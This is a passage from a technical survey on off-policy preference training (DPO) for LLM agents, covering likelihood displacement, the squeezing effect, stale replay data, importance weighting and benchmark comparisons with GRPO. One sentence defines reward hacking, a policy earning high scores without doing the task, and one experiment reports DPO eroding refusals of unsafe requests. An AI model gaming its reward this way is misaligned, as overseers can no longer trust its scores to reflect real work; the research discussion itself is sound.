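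Long attempts also make perfectly fresh data harder to obtain. If a booking takes ten minutes and an update takes one, an agent that keeps training will have changed ten times by the time the attempt ends. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that semi-online training suits agents because the model can keep learning while slow attempts finish. In their mathematics experiments, using data up to 99 updates old did not measurably worsen DPO's results.

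## Why can training on old pairs become unstable, and what helps?

In most of the previous section's experiments, old data slowed learning or lowered the final score. DPO can also fail more seriously, with the policy deteriorating while the loss keeps falling. Old pairs make this more likely, but it can also happen with fresh pairs.

### How both probabilities can fall

The loss depends only on the difference between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's, so it doesn't determine the value of either one. Suppose the starting policy, which is also the reference, gives the winner a log-probability of −20 and the loser −22. The last two rows show different training results that have exactly the same loss.

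| | Winner | Loser | Difference in log-ratios | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −22 | 0 | 0.693 |
| The winner rises | −15 | −30 | 13 | 0.241 |
| Both fall | −25 | −40 | 13 | 0.241 |

In the last row, the winner is about 148 times less likely than before training, and the loser about 66 million times less likely.

The second kind of result is common partly because a log-probability cannot rise above zero. If the winning action's log-probability starts at −2, it can rise by at most 2, while the losing action's can fall without limit. At β = 0.1, the policy predicts the label with 95% confidence only when the difference in log-ratios reaches about 29, so at least 27 of that must come from making the losing action less likely.

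*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for when the winners' log-probability falls while the preference loss improves. This is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good text, such as when an agent writes "set the party size to four" less often and "choose four guests" more often.

### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues also found harmful cases, even when they trained on a single pair of one-word answers. They asked each model whether it agreed with a statement, and gave it a round of SFT on the preferred word before the preference training. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98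 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

Their explanation starts with how a language model scores the next token. The model multiplies its internal state, a list of numbers, by a vector that belongs to each token. Take an invented model with two numbers, one for agreement and one for mildness, and a training pair in which "No" is preferred to "Never". The vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, −1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". If these vectors stay fixed, training moves the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 2). The score of "Never" falls by 5 and that of "No" does not change, so the loss improves. But the score of "Yes" rises by 4, so probability shifts from both words to "Yes". This happens because "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, which the subtraction removes, leaving mostly mildness.

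For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES. Let H₊ be the sum of the model's internal states over the winner's tokens, and H₋ the same sum for the loser. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_+,H_-\rangle-\lVert H_+\rVert^2 .$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the winner's probability, known as displacement. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the loser was often longer than the winner, because internal states for different texts tend to point in similar directions and a longer text adds more states.

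Agents produce many such pairs. Two attempts at the same booking may share nearly all their text and differ in one menu choice. A failed attempt also often runs longer than a successful one.

### The squeezing effect

Another mechanism can occur even when the winner and loser are not similar. A softmax turns the model's scores into token probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that when training lowers one token's probability, that token's score falls by the step size times 1 minus its probability, while every other token's score rises in proportion to its own probability. The most likely of those other tokens therefore gains most.

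The table gives an invented example with three buttons and a step size of 1.

| Button | Before | After a push against A | After a push against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 72.9% | 88.0% |
| B | 19.9% | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.02% |

Lowering the probability of A, the most likely option, spreads probability to the other options. Lowering C's probability frees less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet A gains 8 points, almost all from B. Ren and Sutherland call this shift toward the most likely option the *squeezing effect*. It is strongest when the rejected option is already unlikely and the distribution has a sharp peak.

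A complete DPO update also pushes the winner's probability up. At the first token where the winner and loser differ, both pushes are conditioned on the same preceding text, so in this simple model their effects on all other candidate tokens cancel. After that token, they no longer cancel because the preceding texts differ. A booking action contains a written thought, so most of a loser's tokens can come after that point.

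Ren and Sutherland tracked these changes in models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the log-probabilities of winning answers, losing answers and reworded versions of both fell. To see where the probability had gone, they measured the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the winning answer. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens need not form a good answer, and a policy that concentrates on them can start repeating phrases.

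*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply. Ordinary training shrinks errors fastest in these directions, but training against a losing response makes them grow fastest there. For example, an error that shrinks by 10% per step falls to 0.5% of its original size in 50 steps, while one that grows by 10% per step becomes 117 times as large. The paper proposes sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours flatter regions of the loss, and proves that it reduces squeezing.

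Pushing losers down also has benefits. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the pull towards winners from the push away from losers. The push had no clear effect on what the model moved towards on data like the training set, but it did affect this on unfamiliar data later in training. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than SFT. Removing the push entirely could therefore make preference training less useful.

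### Why stale losers make it worse

A loser in a replay buffer was a plausible action for the version of the agent that produced it. If training has since taught the agent to avoid that action, it resembles button C in the table. The softmax makes the push larger on such unlikely tokens. The push is 0.999 for a token with probability 0.001, but 0.2 for a token with probability 0.8.

The DPO weight, 1 − σ(m), should counteract this, because the margin m grows and the weight shrinks as the loser becomes less likely than under the reference policy. This protection is weak when β is small. In the example where both probabilities fell, the loser is 66 million times less likely than at the start, but at β = 0.1 the pair still has 43% of its initial weight. If the loser was already unlikely under the reference policy, the weight offers no protection at first, because the margin depends only on changes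 from the reference. Refreshing the reference also removes the protection at first, because it resets the weight to one half, even for mistakes that the agent has long avoided.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, gives a similar explanation for squeezing, attributing it to "easy negatives", losers that the model already separates well from the winner. The loss on such a pair is small, but the loser's part of the gradient can remain disproportionately large.

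In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested the source of winners and the source of losers separately. They trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. Some winners and losers were the models' own answers. The other winners came from the dataset's solutions, and the other losers came from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of test answers that earned GPT-4's top mark.

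| Winner | Loser | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own answer | Own answer | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset solution | Own answer | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own answer | Weaker model's answer | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset solution | Weaker model's answer | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The smaller model scored below its starting point after both kinds of training on another model's losing answers. The larger model did not show this pattern. An agent's own old failures also resemble its current text more than another model's answers do, so these figures probably overstate the risk of training from a replay buffer.

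### Too many passes over the same pairs

Even useful pairs can do harm if training repeats them too many times. When a pair has a single label, no finite margin minimises the loss, so the loss keeps falling while further passes fit incidental features of the stored text or make the rejected trajectories even less likely. This over-optimisation on a fixed buffer can happen even when every label is correct.

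Yan and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a small artificial problem with four prompts and ten possible responses. The probabilities of the preferred responses rose at first, but fell as training continued for up to 500 passes, while responses that appeared in no pair became more likely. The problem exaggerates the effect, since real DPO runs usually make only a few passes. On chat data, though, a 33-billion-parameter DPO model's accuracy on preference pairs improved much more slowly after the second pass, which Yan and colleagues interpreted as overfitting. A separate reward model trained on the same data was more stable.

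Their mathematical explanation is less convincing than their experiments. They show that the loss is more sensitive to the loser's probability than to the winner's, by the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, and conclude that the pull on the winner fades while the push on the loser grows. But training changes parameters, and a small parameter change moves a probability in proportion to its size. This cancels the ratio and leaves the equal and opposite pushes on log-probabilities in DPO's gradient. The imbalance must come from the mechanisms above, such as shared internal states, squeezing and the upper limit on the winner's log-probability.

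A growing buffer delays over-optimisation because new pairs keep arriving, but the learner still trains on old pairs repeatedly. If it samples ten pairs for every new one it stores, it uses each pair about ten times on average. The ratio of training to collection therefore affects stability as well as cost.

### Importance weights and clipping

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO handle old data through *importance weights*. To estimate an average over the current policy π from attempts by a behaviour policy μ, multiply each attempt's contribution by the ratio of its probabilities:

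$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[f(\tau)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\Big[f(\tau)\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid h_t)}\Big].$$

The website's probabilities cancel, as they did in trajectory-level DPO. The formula is exact if μ could have produced every attempt π might make, but the product varies enormously for long attempts. Suppose each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. For attempts of 100 tokens, weighted stored data is worth about 37% as much as fresh data. For 1,000 tokens, 100,000 stored attempts are worth about five fresh ones, because a few huge weights dominate the average.

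PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token with its own ratio, r. This ignores the way earlier changes in the policy alter which histories the agent reaches, so it is only an approximation. With the clipping described earlier, they maximise the smaller of two quantities:

$$\min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),$$

where A is the advantage. Clipping stops some updates completely and leaves others alone.

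| Old token | Ratio r | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|
| From a success, now more common | 3 | None |
| From a success, now rare | 0.1 | One-tenth of the usual strength |
| From a failure, now rare | 0.1 | None |
| From a failure, now more common | 3 | Three times the usual strength |

The case in the third row causes trouble in DPO. Once a bad token's probability has fallen by more than 20%, clipping removes the gradient that would lower it further, but DPO has no such cut-off. Even when recorded probabilities serve as the reference, the ratio affects a pair's weight only through a logarithm and a sigmoid, so the weight falls slowly. A loser that has become ten times less likely, paired with an unchanged winner, still has a weight of 0.44 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a fresh pair.

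In return, DPO never multiplies an update by a large importance ratio, and in theory it does not need that ratio to reach the best policy. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen et al., 2025) shows this for a related method, AGRO. For each prompt, AGRO takes the reward minus β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy, and minimises the variance of this quantity over the stored responses. At the best policy the quantity equals β log Z for every response, so its variance is zero whichever policy generated the responses. If the data have full support, no other policy achieves zero variance. In a small artificial problem, AGRO converged to the best policy from another policy's data, while a policy gradient with a divergence penalty but no importance weights did not.

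The missing correction therefore doesn't make DPO's ideal solution wrong, but it matters because real training stops short of that solution. An exact correction would be impractical because each pair would need the product of two attempts' weights, which would vary even more than a single attempt's weight.

### Replay with ratios: the RePO experiment

*RePO* (Replay-Enhanced Policy Optimization; Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a replay buffer to GRPO. It stores each answer with its generation probabilities, as Agent Q does. Agent Q uses these probabilities as a reference policy, while RePO uses them as the denominator of the clipped ratio.

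Each RePO update combines eight fresh answers per problem with up to eight stored ones and calculates advantages separately for the two groups. Pooling the answers instead lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 43.6% to 27.2%, perhaps because old scores distort the average that GRPO compares new answers with. Training makes three passes over 1,024 mathematics problems, and replay begins only in the third. The oldest data are then two passes old, so the experiment does not test a long-lived buffer.

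The choice of what to replay made a large difference. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

| Stored answers that RePO replays | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 38.4 |
| Random | 30.6 | 35.4 |
| All | 23.8 | 41.5 |
| Most recent | 35.8 | 42.3 |
| Highest-scoring | 28.4 | 43.6 |
| Groups with the most varied scores | 29.4 | 36.5 |

Replaying the most recent answers helped both models. Replaying everything made the first model worse than no replay at all, despite the clipped ratios.

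In the main comparison, RePO beat GRPO on all five models, by 0.3 to 18.4 percentage points. The largest gain is doubtful because it is measured against a GRPO score of 17.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whereas the same model without replay scored 28.2% in the table above. RePO scored 35.8%, so its gain over the higher baseline is 7.6 points. Li and colleagues also chose the replay rules that did best on these tests, which favours RePO somewhat.

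Adding stored answers gave more improvement per extra minute than adding fresh ones, but fresh answers gave far more in total. With four fresh answers per problem, Qwen3-1.7B reached 21.1%. Adding four stored answers raised this to 25.9% and took 15% more time, while using eight fresh answers instead raised it to 39.5% but doubled the time. Adding eight stored answers to eight fresh ones raised the share of steps with a nonzero gradient from 31.2% to 46.1%, because stored answers can supply a mix of successes and failures when all the fresh ones score the same.

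### Instability with fresh data

On-policy training has problems too. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that PPO may need thousands of attempts to find one solution to a hard programming problem. PPO then makes only a small, clipped update, because a larger one could make the policy collapse, and discards the solution. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists two more problems with reinforcement learning from a reward model: *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns high scores without doing the task well, and *mode collapse*, in which its outputs lose their variety. Mismatched generation software can also ruin a run, as an earlier section described.

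The two baselines in RePO may be another sign of instability. With the same model and nominally the same method, GRPO scored 17.4% in one table and "no replay" scored 28.2% in another. Either the settings differed or training on fresh data varied by more than ten points between runs.

Likelihood displacement can also occur with fresh pairs. Razin and colleagues had two chat models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained each model with DPO on its own answers, with refusal as the only goal. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were already refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Refusal rates on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. The similarity between preferred and rejected answers was enough to cause these drops without any stale data.

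### Holding the winner in place

The most direct remedy for displacement is to add an SFT term, −λ log π(winner), to the DPO loss. The loss then depends on the winner's probability as well as the difference. In the example at the start of this section, letting both probabilities fall lowered the DPO loss by 0.45. With λ = 0.1, the winner's fall of 5 nats adds 0.5 to the loss, so the same change now raises the total by 0.05.

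In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals, but removing pairs with similar responses raised the refusal rate more. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more brought the problem back. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs wastes a lot of data when each attempt requires loading fourteen live web pages. An SFT term keeps all the pairs, but on a replay buffer it also trains the agent to imitate the older versions that produced the winners.

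Yan and colleagues instead pushed losers down less strongly by giving them a smaller β than winners. This improved poem writing, but with the winners' β at 0.1, lowering the losers' β below about 0.08 brought no consistent further gain. They warn that lowering it too far makes the method similar to SFT.

To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland run SFT on both the winners and the losers before DPO, which makes the losers likely enough for DPO to push down without much squeezing. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the ordinary version, winning 47% of comparisons as judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as making the losers more on-policy. The method suits a single round of training on another model's answers, but it is riskier for an agent that keeps working between updates,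 because the agent is deliberately made to relearn old mistakes.

Soft Policy Optimization avoids the problem by giving each attempt its own target instead of comparing two. With β = 0.1 and a starting policy that succeeds 40% of the time, a successful answer's target log-ratio is 0.92, which makes it 2.5 times as likely as before. A failed answer's target is −9.1. If a winner's log-ratio fell to −5, the loss would push it back up. On programming problems, this method beat PPO when each model had ten tries, and it could learn from old attempts. But it needs an estimate of each task's starting success rate. Cohen and colleagues sampled 800 answers per problem to get this estimate, and a booking agent could not make 800 trial bookings per request.

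### Weighting pairs by current probability

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) keeps every pair but reduces the influence of those that the current policy would be unlikely to produce. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight for the winner and a weight for the loser, where

$$w(x,y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\Big).$$

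The denominator is the average probability of a token the policy would sample at that point. Text typical of the current policy therefore has a weight near 1, and text whose tokens are half as probable as this average has a weight of 0.5. Training treats the weights as constants, so the policy cannot lower the loss by changing them.

Dividing by the length |y| keeps the weights from becoming too small to use. Without it, the product for a 200-token text whose tokens are each half as probable as usual would be about 10⁻⁶⁰. WPO's weight is not a true importance weight, both because of this division and because the formula never uses the behaviour policy's probabilities. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also criticises WPO as an incorrect off-policy correction, but found that it consistently improved on DPO.

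Zhou and colleagues trained on pairs from other models, then on a mixture of five answers per prompt from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| DPO, other models' pairs | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| WPO, other models' pairs | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| DPO, mixed pairs | 37.9 | 44.2 |
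| WPO, mixed pairs | 42.0 | 45.8 |
| WPO, mixed pairs plus other models' pairs for missing prompts | 43.1 | 48.6 |

Using only the loser's weight worked about as well as using both weights, while using only the winner's weight usually did worse than ordinary DPO. This fits the explanation based on stale losers, because the loser's weight shrinks the updates that squeeze probability most.

In a replay buffer, weighting only by the loser also helps preserve the influence of rare successes on difficult bookings, which are the old attempts most worth keeping. The winner's weight would reduce that influence. The loser's weight reduces it only when the paired failure is out of date, and that failure can be replaced with a newer one on the same task.

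WPO does not stop winners from becoming less likely. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech generator to prefer real recordings to its own output. At β = 0.1, both DPO and WPO lowered the probability of every recording the researchers checked, and both made the generated speech slightly harder to recognise than before training.

### Discarding old pairs and adding fresh ones

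An age limit on the buffer removes outdated rejected trajectories and caps the number of passes over each pair. The best evidence for it comes from RePO, where training on recent answers beat training on the full buffer by 12 points on one model and less than a point on the other. There is no equivalent test for DPO. Age is also an imperfect measure of how much a pair differs from what the agent would do now, because some choices hardly change over hundreds of updates while others change in ten. An age limit discards old pairs of both kinds, along with rare successes, so it makes sense to exempt successes on tasks the agent still usually fails.

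In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, adding fresh pairs helped much more than reweighting old ones. Switching from other models' pairs to mixed pairs raised DPO's scores by 17.3 and 16.0 points, while adding WPO's weights raised them by 3.8 and 5.6 points. The comparison is biased toward the mixed pairs because GPT-4 Turbo supplied some of their answers, labelled the pairs and judged the final test. Even so, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that weighting does not fully close the gap to on-policy training. Fresh pairs include rejected answers that the policy still produces, which reweighting cannot add to an old buffer.

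### Tuning β

A larger β limits both displacement and over-optimisation because it makes each pair's weight shrink sooner. At β = 0.01, the difference in log-ratios must reach 294 before the policy predicts a label with 95% confidence, compared with about 29 at β = 0.1.

Vu and colleagues measured how much this can matter using the percentage of words that a speech recogniser got wrong, which was 3.9% before training.

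| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.6 | 29.8 |
| WPO | 4.8 | 25.6 |

Two other methods, APO-zero and NCA, stayed between 3.7% and 3.8% at both settings. Their losses act on the winner and the loser separately, not only on the difference between them. Yet Zhou and colleagues used 0.01 successfully for chat models, so a β that is safe for one task can fail badly on another.

The winner's probability is a useful warning sign but a poor guide to when to stop training. Vu and colleagues found cases where the recordings became more likely while the speech got worse, and others where they became less likely while it improved. For the booking agent, the reliable way to check β, the number of passes and the age limit is to measure the success rate of new attempts, so even training from a replay buffer has to include some new attempts.

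## On agent tasks, does off-policy preference training match on-policy reinforcement learning?

Off-policy preference training sometimes matches on-policy reinforcement learning on agent tasks. In the most direct comparison, a form of step-level DPO matched GRPO on a customer-service task while using about an eighth of the resources per update. In another experiment, DPO on stored data succeeded only about half as often as GRPO on a shopping task. The two experiments used DPO in very different ways, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

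### Expert actions against the model's own mistakes

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with SFT, ETO, GRPO and a new method, also called Agentic-DPO. The new method begins with a round of SFT on expert trajectories. Then, for each history in those trajectories, the current model generates four candidate next actions. The method discards candidates that it cannot parse or that use the same tool and arguments as the expert's action. The expert's action becomes the winner, and the remaining candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability becomes the loser. Both actions follow the same history, so this is step-level DPO, with the SFT model as a frozen reference.

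Suppose an expert booking a table has found the right restaurant, but the party size is still set to two. The expert's next action changes it to four. If the current agent would most likely press the reserve button instead, the preference pair trains it to set the party size first. The browser never carries out the rejected action, so the training needs no contact with the website.

The current model generates new rejected responses at the start of each of five rounds. Throughout training, an SFT term raises the probability of the expert's actions. The method also presents each pair in several formats, with different names for the same tools, so that the model learns which action to choose and not just how to word it.

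Agentic-DPO assumes that any action different from the expert's is worse. That assumption is doubtful on a booking page, where an agent can set either the date or the party size first and still succeed.

The table shows success rates in percent on τ-bench retail. In this benchmark, an agent handles customer service for a shop by talking with a simulated customer and calling tools, such as one that finds an account by name and zip code.

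| Training | 2B model | 4B model | 9B model | Cost per update at 9B, relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 | – |
| SFT | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 | 1 |
| SFT with varied formats | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 | Not reported |
| DFT, a reweighted form of SFT | 25.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 | Not reported |
| ETO | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 | Not reported |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 | 13.6 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 | 1.6 |

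At 9 billion parameters, Agentic-DPO and GRPO perform about equally, since Agentic-DPO's lead is smaller than the variation between its three runs. Both score far above SFT. ETO averages 20.9, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.8. With the smaller models, ETO came within four points of GRPO, so its result at 9B looks more like instability than a fixed limit of trajectory-level DPO.

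Each GRPO update takes so long because it needs new conversations with the simulated customer. The explanation for Agentic-DPO's 1.6 covers only processing two actions instead of one, so the figure may leave out the time needed to generate the rejected actions. Total training time also depends on the number of updates.

GRPO may have had a weak configuration. On StableToolBench, a test of choosing and calling tools, it used groups of four attempts. Chen and Yuille report that all four often had the same score, which left the model nothing to learn from. If the τ-bench runs also used groups of four, an agent that succeeds 22% of the time on every task would get no training signal from 37% of its groups. With groups of eight, that share would fall to 14%, though each group would require twice as many attempts.

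The paper takes its training trajectories from the released τ-bench retail data and tests on the released retail tasks, but does not describe a separation between them. Memorised solutions could therefore account for some of the success, though they are unlikely to account for most of it, because SFT on the same trajectories reached only 21.7%.

### What the result depends on

Chen and Yuille removed parts of the method one at a time, but on StableToolBench, not on τ-bench. The table shows accuracy in percent.

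| Version | Qwen3.5, 2B | Gemma 3, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 | 65.4 |
| SFT with varied formats | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 76.5 |
| Without varied formats | 88.0 | 74.4 |
| Without the SFT term during preference training | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Without the initial round of SFT | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without the initial SFT, the models drifted into text that the benchmark could not parse as tool calls, so every answer failed. Preference training without the SFT term left both models worse than SFT with varied formats did. This fits the previous section's account of DPO lowering the probability of preferred responses along with rejected ones.

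The settings explain why the SFT term matters so much. The method sets β to 0.008 and divides it by the square root of the longer action's length, which gives 0.001 for a 64-token action. At that value, the difference in log-ratios would have to reach about 2,900 before the policy predicted a label with 95% confidence. A pair's weight therefore stays near one half throughout training, whereas DPO normally reduces the weight as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly.

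With the same settings, the paper's formula implies that the preference term at the start of training pushes the model in the same direction as the SFT term but with only 0.8% of its strength, before the correction for length. Yet on τ-bench, the 9B model scored 17.6 points higher with Agentic-DPO than with SFT on varied formats. Part of the explanation may be that the SFT push fades as the expert's action becomes more probable, while the push against a chosen mistake does not. An ablation on τ-bench would provide better evidence.

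Agentic-DPO only partly tests replay, because it pairs stored expert winners with losers that the current model wrote at the start of the round. In an agent's replay buffer, the losers would be old too, and the winners would come from earlier versions of the agent instead of an expert. The experiment therefore supports storing good actions and replacing bad ones, which agrees with the earlier evidence that stale losers cause most of the harm.

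It is less clear how often the rejected trajectories need replacing. On StableToolBench, the 9B model reached its best score after one round, while the 2B model improved over several rounds and then began to overfit. Each round also added training, so these results do not isolate the effect of new rejected trajectories. The 9B model also had little room to improve, since SFT with varied formats had already reached 92.2%.

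### Where stored pairs fell far behind

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable comparison in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. They trained two Llama models and a Qwen model, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena. WebArena is a set of working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged here over the three models. A transition is one action and its result.

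| Training | Real transitions | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| DPO | 40,000 | 33.9 | 62.8 | 5.0 |
| PPO | 80,000 | 64.1 | 67.0 | 6.3 |
| GRPO | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |

On WebShop, GRPO scored 30 points higher than DPO. GRPO had twice as many transitions as DPO, but that probably does not explain the whole gap, because DPO had twice as many as SFT and gained almost nothing from them. The DPO pairs may have been poor. The paper classes DPO as offline imitation learning and does not describe how it built the pairs. In both the ETO and Agent Q experiments, though, trajectory-level DPO clearly improved on SFT on WebShop. The 30-point gap shows that DPO on stored data can fail badly where GRPO succeeds, but it does not show that DPO would also fail with well-built pairs.

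The lead was much smaller on ALFWorld, and PPO's average there doesn't show the drop to 47.0% for the smallest model. No method worked on WebArena, where the test has 165 tasks, so the gap between DPO and GRPO amounts to two or three tasks.

On AppWorld, where an agent carries out everyday tasks by writing code for simulated apps, *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on fresh attempts outperformed methods based on DPO. These comparisons favour training on fresh attempts over ordinary DPO on stored pairs. Unlike ordinary DPO, Agentic-DPO compares single actions, refreshes the rejected ones and keeps an SFT term, but no experiment shows which of these differences matters most on long tasks.

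### A research agent with no online training

*OffSeeker* goes further in favor of stored data, claiming that online reinforcement learning is unnecessary for building a good research agent. Its 8-billion-parameter agent searches the web, reads pages and runs code. It first learned by supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 trajectories from stronger models. The fine-tuned model then attempted each question several times, and a language model scored the attempts for correctness, logic and overall quality. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four pairs per question and about 21,000 in total. Trajectory-level DPO then trained the model on these pairs without collecting any new attempts.

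The next table compares the agent with WebExplorer-8B, which was trained with online reinforcement learning. Scores are percentages of correct answers. BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure facts, Humanity's Last Exam contains difficult academic questions, and WebWalkerQA requires following links within websites.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B after online training |
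|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp (English) | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

OffSeeker and WebExplorer each score higher on three of the six tests. But OffSeeker had already tied WebExplorer on GAIA and passed it on WebWalkerQA before DPO began, so much of its performance comes from its large SFT dataset. WebExplorer's SFT used 13,000 trajectories. WebExplorer's scores here come from the OffSeeker team's tests, not from its developers.

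DPO improved OffSeeker on every test, but only slightly. The gain was four questions out of 103 on GAIA and one task out of 100 on XBench-DeepSearch. The paper reports all improvements over baselines as statistically significant, which is hard to believe for a gain of one task.

Online reinforcement learning sometimes adds far more than DPO. On BrowseComp-ZH, DPO raised OffSeeker from 24.2 to 26.6, while online reinforcement learning raised WebSailor-v2, another research agent, from 28.3 to 44.1. WebSailor-v2 also gained 6.7 to 10.9 points on GAIA, the English BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam. But online training does not always produce a large gain. With it, the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive fell from 15.7 to 15.1 on BrowseComp-ZH and rose from 35.0 to 38.0 on XBench-DeepSearch.

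These agents differ in too many ways for their gains to be attributed to the training method alone. WebSailor-v2 has 30 billion parameters, and each agent had its own questions, tools and SFT data. The length of their attempts also differed. OffSeeker allowed 128,000 tokens per attempt in SFT but only 48,000 in DPO. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH rises from 3.5% with a 16,000-token limit to 30.0% with 128,000, so the hardest questions need long attempts. DPO could not train on the longest attempts in full, which may have kept OffSeeker's gain on that test small.

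The most useful comparison would start DPO and GRPO from the same SFT model. *OffSeeker* includes a GRPO run from an SFT model of the same size, but mainly to measure GRPO's cost, and the main results omit that run.

### What fresh attempts add

An agent that makes new attempts during training experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from this. They measured *pass@K*, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. If training only made a model's existing successes more frequent, the untrained model should catch up as K grows. It often did in earlier studies of single answers, but in these multi-turn tasks the agent trained with GRPO stayed ahead.

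Its lead depended on having enough turns. The table shows pass@8, in percent, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. FrozenLake is a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. DeepCoder-MT tests programming with feedback, BFCL tests tool calls, and InterCode-SQL tests database queries.

| Task | Untrained, a quarter of the turns | GRPO, a quarter of the turns | Untrained, all turns | GRPO, all turns |
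|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

With a quarter of the turns, GRPO gave no advantage on any of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues then compared single actions chosen from the same situation. They could do this reliably on two tasks: FrozenLake, which is simple enough to calculate the value of every move, and DeepCoder-MT, where unit tests can score each version of a program. The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of situations on FrozenLake and 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT.

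When they inserted a wrong action just before the choice, the result reversed, and the trained model chose better in 65.7% and 67.3% of cases. After the wrong action, it succeeded in 51.3% of FrozenLake attempts, against 38.6% for the untrained model, and in 38.5% of DeepCoder-MT attempts, against 22.9%. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* also lists recovery from setbacks among the behaviours learned through training.

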